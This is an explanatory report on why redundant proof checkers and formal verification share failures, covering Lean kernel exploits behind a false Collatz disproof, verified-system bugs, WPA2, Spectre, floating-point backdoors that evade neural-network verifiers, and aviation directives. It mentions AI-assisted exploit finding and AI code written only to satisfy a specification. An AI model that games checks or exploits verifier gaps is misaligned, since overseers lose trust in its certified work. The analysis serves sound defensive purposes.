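A single version fails with probability E[θ], so anyone who assumed independence would predict E[θ]² for the pair. The difference between the two is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. By definition, the variance is the average of (θ − E[θ])². Multiplying out the square gives E[θ²] − 2E[θ]² + E[θ]², which equals E[θ²] − E[θ]². Therefore:

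E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Variance is never negative, so two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A single version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, or one in a thousand. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Once the first version has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second version fails with probability 0.1 rather than 0.001.

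| Number of versions | All fail, if independent | All fail, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10 million |

Extra versions can also be useless. If every version fails on the same one input in a thousand and on no others, five versions together fail as often as a single version. This happens when the specification contains an error and every programmer follows the specification faithfully.

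The formula assumes that both authors draw from the same pool of possible programs. Two deliberately different methods could find different inputs hard. Ghanem gives the general form, in which *b* and *t* are the two methods' chances of failing on a given input:

P(both fail) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative when one tends to succeed where the other fails. If the two methods fail on entirely different inputs, they never fail together, which is better than failing independently. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller had shown that deliberately varied methods could in principle achieve this.

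Ghanem argues that existing standards use the wrong criteria for independence. Under IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, a reviewer is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model, or models trained on the same public code. Ghanem would instead plant known flaws and measure whether the reviewer misses the developer's own flaws more often than it misses flaws from elsewhere. An authority could test pairs of checkers similarly, by measuring how often the second accepts false proofs that the first accepted.

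### When someone chooses the input

All these figures are averages over random inputs. An applicant who wants to cheat needs only one invalid proof that every checker accepts, however rare such proofs are.

To see how much this matters, suppose the previous example has a million possible inputs, 10,000 of them hard, and each version fails on each hard input with probability 0.1, separately from the others. Two versions will then share about 100 failures, and the chance that they share none is below one in 10⁴⁰. With five versions, the expected number of shared failures is 10,000 × 0.1⁵ = 0.1, so there is still nearly a 10% chance that at least one input defeats all five. On random inputs, five versions fail together only once in ten million. (Real failures come in clusters, since one bug usually affects many inputs, so the exact figures would differ.)

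The applicant must still find such an input, and extra checkers make it rarer.

### The false Collatz disproof

Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was an input of this kind. It exploited the way Lean's kernel handled some inductive types, which people define by listing the ways to build their values. A list of numbers, for instance, is either empty or a number followed by another list. A nested inductive type contains itself inside some other type, such as a family tree defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees. Lean's kernel handles such a definition by generating a helper type, here a special-purpose list of trees.

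Types can also have parameters, as "list of numbers" has the parameter "numbers". A parameter is a *phantom* if none of the data stored in the type mentions it. According to de Moura, the kernel left phantom parameters out of the helper type it generated, so it never checked them. An attacker could put a badly formed expression in one and use it to prove False. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the expression, so an attacker had to send the definition directly to the kernel.

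Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, did check that spot. But a week-old copy had an unrelated bug in how it handled *projections*, expressions that take one piece out of a structured value. A projection names the type of value it applies to, and this copy didn't check the name. In the false proof, the spot that the official kernel didn't check contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

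The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) attributes this to the nature of the kernel's bug. An attacker can put anything in an unchecked spot, including something that exploits a bug in another checker. In effect, the official kernel's bug left nanoda as the only defence.

A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the kernel's code. He was working on a machine-checked proof that lean4lean is correct, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura says completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

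Someone who had run the official kernel, lean4lean and the old nanoda might therefore have counted three acceptances from programs written by different people in three languages, although just two bugs accounted for all three acceptances.

### Two readings of the same failure

For de Moura, a second checker still helps because the attack needed two bugs. For Paulson, it failed because one attacker had both.

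An honest author is extremely unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs by accident, so de Moura's reading fits honest mistakes better, while Paulson's fits deliberate cheating. How much the second checker protects against cheating depends on how hard its bug was to find, which remains unclear. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug publicly before Kumar released his proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model he used had seen the report, in which case finding the second bug would have taken almost no effort.

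Breitner suggested another explanation, that both bugs came to light at about the same time because AI models had just become good enough to find them. If so, using several checkers would give less protection than calculated for an attacker who has a usable bug in each one on 10% of days. The calculation assumed that those days were independent, but a new model that can find bugs in all the checkers would make them coincide.

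Attackers can also learn from a published fix how to exploit every copy that still has the bug. Comparator.live, an online service that runs Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, now uses nanoda by default, and its maintainers follow nanoda's updates daily. But fast automatic updates can spread new bugs, as happened in 2024 when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed customers' computers. An authority could reduce this risk by running the old and new versions side by side for a time and requiring both to accept each proof. A new bug in the update then couldn't let through anything that the old version rejects, although the old version might also reject good proofs that use new features.

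### Five kernels for one proof

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers and proving some of them correct. They maintain the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs checkers on a common set of tests. The tests include the Collatz exploit and a related case, so developers of other checkers can see whether theirs accept either one. Breitner counted 36 checkers there in December 2026.

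The strictest mode of Lean's *lake check* command runs a proof through five kernels. The command works inside a sandbox that limits what hostile code can do to the computer.

| Kernel | Language | Origin | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Lean's developers | None |
| nanoda | Rust | Written independently by Bailey | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | Written by Carneiro, closely following the official kernel | In progress |
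| con-leche | Lean | Written by Claude under Breitner's supervision | Consistent, assuming set theory is |
| con-ron | Rust | AI translation of con-leche | Follows con-leche's method |

Con-leche grew out of an idea Breitner had tried and dropped. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic based on sets. This would have shown that each accepted proof was sound, but nothing about the program as a whole. The modified version handled a large part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use.

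Con-leche instead comes with one proof that covers everything it will ever accept. The proof interprets each Lean type as a set and each value of that type as a member of the set. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so there can be no proof of False. De Moura says this rules out programming mistakes in the kernel. Con-leche is also fast, executing 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib.

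The consistency proof is about con-leche as its Lean source code defines it, but the computer runs a compiled version. That version could behave differently, as the string function did in Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, addresses this risk. Breitner made the translation with AI, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that it follows con-leche's checking method. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, so the same compiler bug is very unlikely to exist in both. Con-ron adds little protection against a mistake in con-leche's method, because it repeats that method.

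Separately written checkers had an early large test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records how each checker did that day. Nanoda accepted the whole proof. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one type in the proof, and the supplied copy of lean4lean couldn't read files from the older version of Lean that Alpöge had used. The official kernel had accepted each part of the compiled project but was still checking the exported file that evening.

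Newer or rebuilt copies solved the problem. Con-leche's current version accepted the proof in just over three minutes, and lean4lean accepted every part after Sutherland raised a time limit for five of them. By the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the proof.

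An authority would need a rule for checkers that decline a proof. If it ignored them, an applicant could include an unusual type that con-leche and con-ron don't support, and would then have to get an invalid proof past only the remaining kernels. It is safer to treat "declined" as "not yet approved" and wait for an updated checker, as the mathematicians in effect did.

### What the five kernels still share

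The table lists five kernels but fewer separate designs. Lean4lean closely follows the official kernel, and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. The official kernel, lean4lean and con-leche also share Lean's runtime, so a memory error in the runtime could affect all three. Nanoda and con-ron do not use it.

All five kernels implement Lean's logic, a type theory. If that logic were contradictory, all five would accept a proof of False even if they were bug-free. Benjamin Werner and Carneiro had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if a slightly extended version of standard set theory is. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that the two also prove exactly the same statements in second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of them. Since a set of whole numbers can represent a real number, these statements include claims like the one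 about the robot arm's stopping distance. A contradiction in Lean's logic would also mean a contradiction in the set theory, so it is probably the flaw an authority has least reason to worry about.

The exported file is a more practical concern. If the exporter wrote a different theorem from the one in the source code, every kernel would check the wrong theorem. The file also contains some of Lean's own conclusions, such as which types qualify for a calculation shortcut, and a checker that copies these inherits any mistakes in them. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* describes a Rust kernel in the Arena that works out two of these conclusions for itself.

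Comparator guards against a substituted theorem by checking that the exported proof establishes exactly the intended statement, which someone writes in a separate file. For the Riemann hypothesis, con-leche's separate comparison tool gave the same answer. Even so, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a user still has to assume that the logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, that no bug affects all the checkers at once, and that the intended statement is right.

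Adding more kernels can't help with that last assumption. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state using Mathlib definitions that experts had already examined, but other statements are much harder to review. Xena describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that someone managed to prove it. That evidence would be much weaker for a safety specification, because leaving out a danger makes the statement easier to prove.

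AI authorship is another shared dependency. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, and AI translated con-leche into con-ron. According to Lean, the coding agent Claude Code wrote all of vow-lean-kernel, another kernel in the Arena. A company could also use Claude to write the proofs that these kernels check. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, solutions from a single model gained least from voting, so the 36 checkers in the Arena may provide far fewer than 36 independent checks.

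Con-leche's proof removes much of this concern. Ghanem, who worries about AI models reviewing each other's work, accepts that formal verification can restore independence for the kinds of fault it covers. If the proof is valid, it doesn't matter that Claude wrote the program. People still have to check that the theorem about con-leche is the one they need, but the theorem is far shorter than the program and its proof.

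Confidence in that proof depends on the official kernel, which checked it. This is circular, since con-leche exists partly because people no longer fully trusted the official kernel. But it is less serious than it sounds, because con-leche's guarantee would be false only if its proof contained an error that triggered a bug in the official kernel, and Claude was trying to write a valid proof. Other kernels can check the proof too. The Arena includes con-leche among its test projects, and kiota accepts it. Whenever a kernel bug came to light, an authority could have the proof rechecked, which would be much quicker than rechecking every certificate con-leche had approved.

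## Whether errors in shared specifications and world models can be caught

A proof checker checks whether a proof establishes a given statement. It cannot determine whether that is the right statement to prove, and using more kernels does not help. If an accredited specification or world model contains an error, every kernel may correctly accept a proof that relies on it.

### Four errors that a sound checker accepts

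A specification can be missing a requirement. The robot arm's specification requires the gripper to stay out of the marked zone, but it doesn't forbid the arm from releasing a casting mid-swing, and the casting could then slide into the zone.

A requirement can also be wrong. If an engineer measures the distance to the centre of the zone instead of its edge, the requirement "always above zero" lets the gripper go anywhere in the zone except its exact centre.

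Some requirements are trivially true. Suppose the distance to a zone counts as zero everywhere inside it, and someone writes "never below zero" instead of "always above zero". Distance is never negative, so every controller passes, including one that sweeps back and forth across the bench.

Finally, the world model can omit something that happens. A model of one arm on an empty floor can't represent a forklift that bumps the arm while it is braking.

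The proofs are valid in all four cases, so a second checker that rejected one would itself have a bug.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even if messages get lost or a server crashes.

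The researchers searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, the rules for keeping the servers consistent. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. Those systems were larger and had far more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the proofs do seem to have prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

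Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Most came from false assumptions about the program's surroundings. For example, Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

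One of the two specification bugs was a missing requirement. A client that gets no reply will send its request again, and the server should not carry out the same request twice. IronFleet's code prevented this, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the protection, and the altered program still passed verification.

IronFleet's developers confirmed this but didn't consider it a bug, because they didn't take the correctness property to include protection against repeats. An accredited specification could cause the same trouble on a larger scale if its writers and the manufacturers who used it disagreed about what it guaranteed.

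The other specification bug was a check in one of Chapar's example programs that could never fail. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message saying it is there. Anyone who sees the message should also be able to see the photo. The check was meant to confirm that the photo had arrived, but it tested for the message a second time, at a point the program could reach only if the message was there.

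The last three bugs were in the verification tools. If the underlying solver crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report any program as verified, even one that asserted something false. A separate set of tools could have exposed that fault, but not the 13 bugs in the shim layer and the specifications.

### What a claim of verification covers

A more recent project contained several of these errors. SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly. In October 2025 the company announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify 62 processor instructions against the official RISC-V specification. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them.

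Because of a copying mistake, the theorem for one instruction assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1, so it proved nothing about that instruction. The theorems for four instructions that load two or four bytes from memory used the specification for loading a single byte. Those proofs and two others were unfinished, and three instructions had no theorem.

The remaining case was a jump instruction. Under the official specification, the instruction adds two numbers and then sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero, so a sum of 1,001 should send the program to address 1,000. SP1 left out the second step. The theorem missed this because it assumed that the sum was already divisible by four, which excluded every input that could reveal the mistake. SP1 crashed on such inputs but would not have certified a false result, and Succinct has since fixed the mistake.

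People found these errors without much difficulty once they looked. The standard RISC-V conformance tests, which compare a device with a reference model, exposed the jump error. Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list each theorem with its assumptions and judge whether the assumptions were reasonable. This audit found the empty theorem and the wrong load specifications. An authority could run the same kind of audit on every specification it accredits.

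The instruction with the empty theorem worked correctly, as did IronFleet's code. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component fails only if it has two matching errors, one in the program and one in the specification or verifier that hides it. Needing two errors is good protection when programmers are trying to build the right thing and use the proof as a check. The protection is weaker when an AI system writes code only to satisfy the specification, because nothing then ensures that the code does what the specification leaves out.

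Ten AI agents wrote the compression library lean-zip and verified it in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it isn't enough on its own, and lean-zip also includes proofs about the compression format.

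*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which Claude attacked a library containing verified code. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified. About 105 million test runs produced no memory errors in the verified code but revealed two flaws outside it.

One flaw was in the code that reads ZIP archives, for which no requirement had been stated or proved. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The other was in Lean's own runtime, which the proofs assumed was correct. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the size of each byte array it stores. If a program requested 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the runtime then tried to read the data into a space of 23 bytes. Lean programs share that runtime, so the second flaw affected far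 more than lean-zip.

In his Xena post, Buzzard proposes four questions to ask when someone says a proof "is checked in Lean". The first two are whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. His miswritten version of Fermat's Last Theorem fails the first question, as do the roughly 38 OpenAI papers whose Lean code doesn't state their main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

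Anyone who can afford a large enough computer can check whether a proof compiles. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to say anything about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem takes expert reading, sometimes a lot of it. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Lean's main library.

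### How Wi-Fi broke while its proofs stayed valid

WPA2 is the protocol that encrypts most Wi-Fi traffic. In 2005, researchers published a security proof for its handshake, the exchange in which a laptop and a router agree on a secret key. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017), the proof established that the key stays secret, and nobody found an attack for more than a decade. The paper then showed that an attacker could decrypt traffic without learning the key.

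When the laptop installs the key, it sets a packet counter to zero. For each packet, it combines the key with the counter to produce a stream of random-looking digits that disguises the packet, and it adds one to the counter. If the router gets no confirmation that the laptop has installed the key, it repeats its last message. The laptop then installs the same key again and resets the counter. An attacker who blocks the confirmation can therefore make the laptop use the same stream twice.

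An example with single digits shows why that is dangerous. Suppose the stream starts with 7, and the laptop disguises a digit by adding 7 and keeping the last digit of the sum. It sends 5 as 2. After the reset, the stream starts with 7 again, so the laptop sends 9 as 6. An attacker who guesses that the first disguised digit was 5 can work out that the stream digit was 7, and then that the digit sent after the reset was 9.

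The key did stay secret, as the 2005 proof required. The encryption method had its own security proof, which assumed that the counter would never repeat under the same key, but nobody had proved that the handshake would ensure this. The gap was both a missing requirement that the handshake install each key only once and an assumption about the encryption that didn't hold in practice. An authority that accredits components separately would have to check that each one guarantees what the others assume.

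Repairing the protocol took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures but argued for them only informally, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presented the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks, based on a standard more than 3,000 pages long. The attacks appear in the model when the countermeasures are left out. The three researchers also proved that the keys stay secret and the handshake is authentic when certain later countermeasures are in place.

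An authority could likewise require any corrected world model to reproduce the known failure before anyone uses it to certify the repair, because a model that can't represent the accident can't show that it won't happen again.

### One omission in many processor models

Researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks in January 2018. The attacks exploit speculative execution, a technique modern processors use to save time. A program might contain the instruction "if the index is below 100, read that entry in the list". If the processor doesn't have the index yet, it guesses the outcome of the comparison from past behaviour and carries on. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results but doesn't restore its cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, to its earlier state.

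To steal a secret, an attacker first runs the program many times with valid indexes, so that the processor starts predicting that the next index will be valid too. The attacker then supplies an index that points beyond the list to a secret number, such as 42. Before the processor finishes checking the index, it reads the 42 and uses it to fetch entry 42 of a second list. It then discards both results, but entry 42 stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each entry in the second list, and the number of the fastest entry is the secret.

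Many security proofs used a model in which the processor finishes each instruction before starting the next and timing doesn't exist. In that model, the comparison always protects the secret. All proofs of confidentiality based on such a model therefore had the same gap, whoever wrote them and whichever checker accepted them. The problem also affected the Chrome browser, which had relied on the rules of a programming language to stop untrusted code from reading other data in the same process. Its developers concluded that software fixes couldn't restore that protection, and relied on separate processes instead.

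The developers of the verified operating-system core seL4 had a better defence than most because they publish what their proofs assume. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the hardware model omits some channels through which information can leak. The proof that secrets don't leak is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which don't include timing. This supports the argument that a world model at least puts assumptions in writing, but it also shows the argument's limits, since a user who reads the warning still has no protection from timing attacks.

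Sison (2026) describes an effort to close the gap by proving that seL4 prevents timing leaks through the processor's internal state. The effort relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, so the guarantee will depend on whether real chips satisfy it.

An omission from a model doesn't void every proof that uses the model. For example, a model that omits speculative execution can still support a proof that a program never crashes, like the ones Claude wrote for 123 libraries, because speculative execution doesn't change a program's results. When an omission is discovered, an authority would need a record of which specifications depend on the missing behaviour. Without that record, it would have to suspend every certificate based on the model.

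### Real numbers in the proof, rounded numbers in the machine

Most proofs about neural networks treat the network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. In the 64-bit format, it equals 1. The order of the steps also matters, since doing the subtraction first gives 1 in both formats.

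Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used these sums to build a hidden switch into a network that recognises handwritten digits. The switch is a small added component that calculates such a sum, and the result determines whether the network behaves normally or gives wrong answers. One of their networks got 98.11% of test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

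Another network's output changed with the order of the additions, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch. On a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, the network got 98.11% of images right when it processed them ten at a time, but only 0.11% one at a time.

The researchers then tried eight verification tools in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the switch that depended on precision and the hardest of the three switches that depended on order. That last switch never went off in any of the environments they tried, but some possible order of additions would set it off. Using several tools didn't help because they shared a world model. The tools use several mathematical methods, but all describe the network in exact arithmetic.

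Even a certifier with a machine-checked proof can issue false certificates for this reason. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested one that certifies that no small change to an image will change the network's answer. The certifier finds the margin *m* by which the winning answer beats the next best. It also calculates a limit *L* on how much the margin can shrink for each unit of change in the image. For changes of size up to ε (here a distance between images, not a residual risk), it issues a certificate if:

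*m* > *L* × ε

With a margin of 4, a limit of 10 and an ε of 0.3, the margin can shrink by at most 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the answer can't change. The certifier calculates exactly, but the network it certifies rounds its calculations.

For three ordinarily trained networks, a search at the standard values of ε found no false certificates. Murray then changed the networks' weights. In a network that recognises digits, the change added a million to every value in the last hidden layer, then cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a computer that adds 0.03 to a million gets a million, and the 0.03 is lost.

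The altered network still recognised 98.33% of test images, down from 98.40%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to two other networks produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates. So the omission was harmless in these tests until somebody deliberately exploited it, much like the bugs in proof kernels.

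### What each remedy catches

The main remedies work on different errors:

| Remedy | Missing requirement | Wrong requirement | Trivially true requirement | Omission from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second specification, proved equivalent | If only one team forgot it | If the teams' mistakes differ | Nearly always | No |
| Breaking the system on purpose | If the system already does what is missing | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
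| Several models, or wider ranges | No | No | No | If a model or range covers it |
| Runtime monitor | No | No | No | If a sensor shows it in time |

**Writing the specification twice.** Two teams could write specifications separately from the same plain-language brief, and someone could then try to prove that each implies the other. A failed attempt can lead to a case on which the specifications disagree. If one covered only the gripper and the other also covered its load, that case might be the long pipe that sweeps across the bench. This method would expose disagreements like the one over repeated requests in IronFleet before accreditation.

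If neither team thinks of a casting that slides into the zone, the equivalence proof will succeed and may create false confidence. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, and people who write specifications probably overlook the same hazards. The method also doesn't test the world model if both teams use the same one.

A test that takes less work is to try to prove something absurd from the specification. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. Nobody would want a counter to behave this way, so the specification had to be incomplete. They recommend that people who didn't write the specification write such tests.

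An authority could also ask for two examples with every specification: a situation that meets all the assumptions at once, and a behaviour that violates the specification. The first request would have exposed the empty SP1 theorem, because no situation meets all its assumptions. The second would expose the mistake in "never below zero", because no behaviour can violate it.

The seven-line change to IronFleet is an example of mutation, which means deliberately damaging a working system and checking whether its proof fails. The robot arm needs 20 centimetres to stop, so its proof should fail if the arm starts braking at 15 centimetres instead of 25. If the proof still passes, the specification or the model is too weak.

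Fonseca and colleagues automated the method with a tool that makes random changes, such as deleting a statement or setting a condition to true. For the three IronFleet functions they tested, the tool took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to produce a version that no longer protected against repeated requests but still passed verification.

Some changes that pass are harmless, so an expert has to review the results. For example, an arm that brakes at 24 centimetres is still safe. Mutation also can't reveal a requirement that the system never met. If no part of the controller deals with dropped castings, there is nothing for a mutation to break. A wrong requirement usually goes undetected too, because the engineers built the system to satisfy it, and most damaging changes will make the proof fail as it should.

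Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to be based on a set of world models, or on a probability distribution over them. If the proof has to hold in every model, one model that includes the forklift is enough to expose the problem. But before Spectre, an authority could have collected many processor models that all left out speculative execution.

World models learned from data may be no more independent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that when a learned world model is combined with the part that chooses or evaluates actions, shared data and representations create common-mode failure.

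They also explain why accurate predictions don't make a model safe. A planner may favour the actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model is right about 999 of 1,000 possible plans but wrongly rates one dangerous plan as safe and fastest. A planner looking for the fastest safe plan will choose the dangerous one every time. Specifications have a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a measure can track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for the measure.

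Another approach is to make one model deliberately pessimistic. Murray does this for rounding. The new certifier calculates the most that rounding could shift the result for any image within the permitted distance, and requires the margin to cover that shift as well. It rejected every certificate the searches had shown to be false, and for most of the networks it rejected few good ones.

Too much pessimism makes certification useless. In the same tests, an existing tool that also allows for 32-bit rounding could certify almost nothing on four of five networks. A wider range also helps only with quantities already in the model. Widening the range for the arm's brakes doesn't help if the model leaves out a forklift. A range for human reactions has to include slow and mistaken ones, which Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond in the 737 MAX did not.

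Monitoring a system while it runs can reveal an omission from the specification or world model that nobody had thought of, provided the omission affects something the monitor measures. A monitor that checked only the results of each program would have missed Spectre, because those results were correct.

Monitors that look for departures from the model can't detect errors in the specification. If the specification wrongly allows a robot arm to swing a pipe across a bench, the arm can do so while moving exactly as the model predicts, so the monitor raises no alarm.

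A warning can also come too late. With a heavy casting, the arm needs 30 centimetres to stop but starts braking only 25 centimetres from the zone. A sensor that detects the weak braking at that point can't keep the gripper out. The arm would have to test its brakes somewhere safe each time it picked up a load.

**Testing and attacking the finished product.** People found many of the errors in this section by comparing a real system with something other than its proof. Conformance tests exposed the faulty jump in SP1, and random tests exposed the flaws around lean-zip. An authority with limited money could start by testing the interfaces between verified and unverified parts. Fonseca and colleagues found their 16 bugs in interface code that was typically only a few hundred lines long, and the test kit they built for it detects 13 of them.

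Gerwin Klein (2021), who led much of the work on seL4's proofs, wrote on the project's mailing list that one way to find what a hardware model leaves out is to study how real hardware goes wrong, as the researchers who discovered Spectre did. By the time they found it, processors had been executing instructions speculatively for more than twenty years.

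## How aviation withdraws and restores approval

Aviation authorities expect some of what they approve to turn out unsafe, and they have a legal procedure for dealing with it. An authority examines a design once and grants a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to that design. Each aircraft's owner then only has to show that it matches the design and is fit to fly. Unlike a production mistake, which may affect a single batch, a design mistake affects the whole fleet, much as an error in an accredited world model would affect every system certified using it.

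When an authority finds such a mistake, it usually issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order that nobody may fly an affected aircraft except as the directive allows. The directive leaves the type certificate in place, and the authority seldom cancels it.

### When an approved design counts as unsafe

The European and American rules for issuing an airworthiness directive apply nearly the same test. The UK kept the EU rule when it left the Union, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.3B Airworthiness directives* requires a directive when a deficiency has made an aircraft unsafe and the same condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft. The American test, in *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002) of the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires that the condition be likely in other products "of the same type design". One mechanic's careless repair therefore doesn't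 normally lead to a directive, but a confusing repair manual might.

According to the CAA's *AMC 21.A.3B(b) Unsafe condition*, an aircraft can be unsafe even though it complies with every applicable requirement. The CAA's *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition* explains that certification relies on accepted assumptions, any of which experience in service can disprove: predicted failure rates for components, models of performance, maintenance that follows the instructions, and a crew with the skill to apply the procedures correctly.

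Under the guidance, the burden of proof also falls on whoever claims that an aircraft is still safe. If a system has malfunctioned in service, the authority assumes an unsafe condition unless someone can show that the aircraft still meets its safety objectives for hazardous and catastrophic failures.

### What a directive orders

A directive identifies the unsafe condition, the aircraft or parts affected, what owners must do and the deadline. The required action may be an inspection, a repair, or a limit on how crews use the aircraft. Under American rules, an operator who ignores a directive commits a new violation with every flight.

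An airworthiness directive (AD) still applies if the owner has modified the aircraft. If the modification interferes with the required work, the owner must ask the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve an *alternative method of compliance*. Anyone may propose one, but it must provide an acceptable level of safety, and nobody may use it before the FAA approves it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a similar procedure. EASA's *Who can approve an extension of the compliance time for an AD?* explains that extra time doesn't count as an alternative unless something else compensates for the added risk. A national authority can grant a temporary exemption when an operator has an urgent and unforeseen need.

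Authorities normally publish a proposed directive and invite comments. In an emergency they skip that step, and the FAA sends the directive straight to known owners, who must comply with it from the moment they receive it.

Most airliners fly outside the country that approved their design, so one authority's order has to reach the others. The authority responsible for the design acts first and notifies its counterparts, which then issue their own directives or adopt the original. The FAA incorporates some foreign directives into its own, with a short list of exceptions, so that airlines and mechanics don't have to reconcile two sets of instructions.

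### The A320 and its flight-control software

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the aircraft's path after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

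JetBlue's technical staff used the recorded flight data to trace the fault to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025) quotes the airline's report to the FAA. Mechanics replaced the computer, the system passed its test, and they judged it fit for continued service. That would have been enough if a component had worn out, but a new computer with the same software could have had the same weakness.

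Investigators had the computers examined at Thales, their manufacturer, while Airbus reviewed the design of the whole flight-control system. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The affected computers all ran L104, a recent version of the software. EASA (2026) later said that a software update had introduced the weakness.

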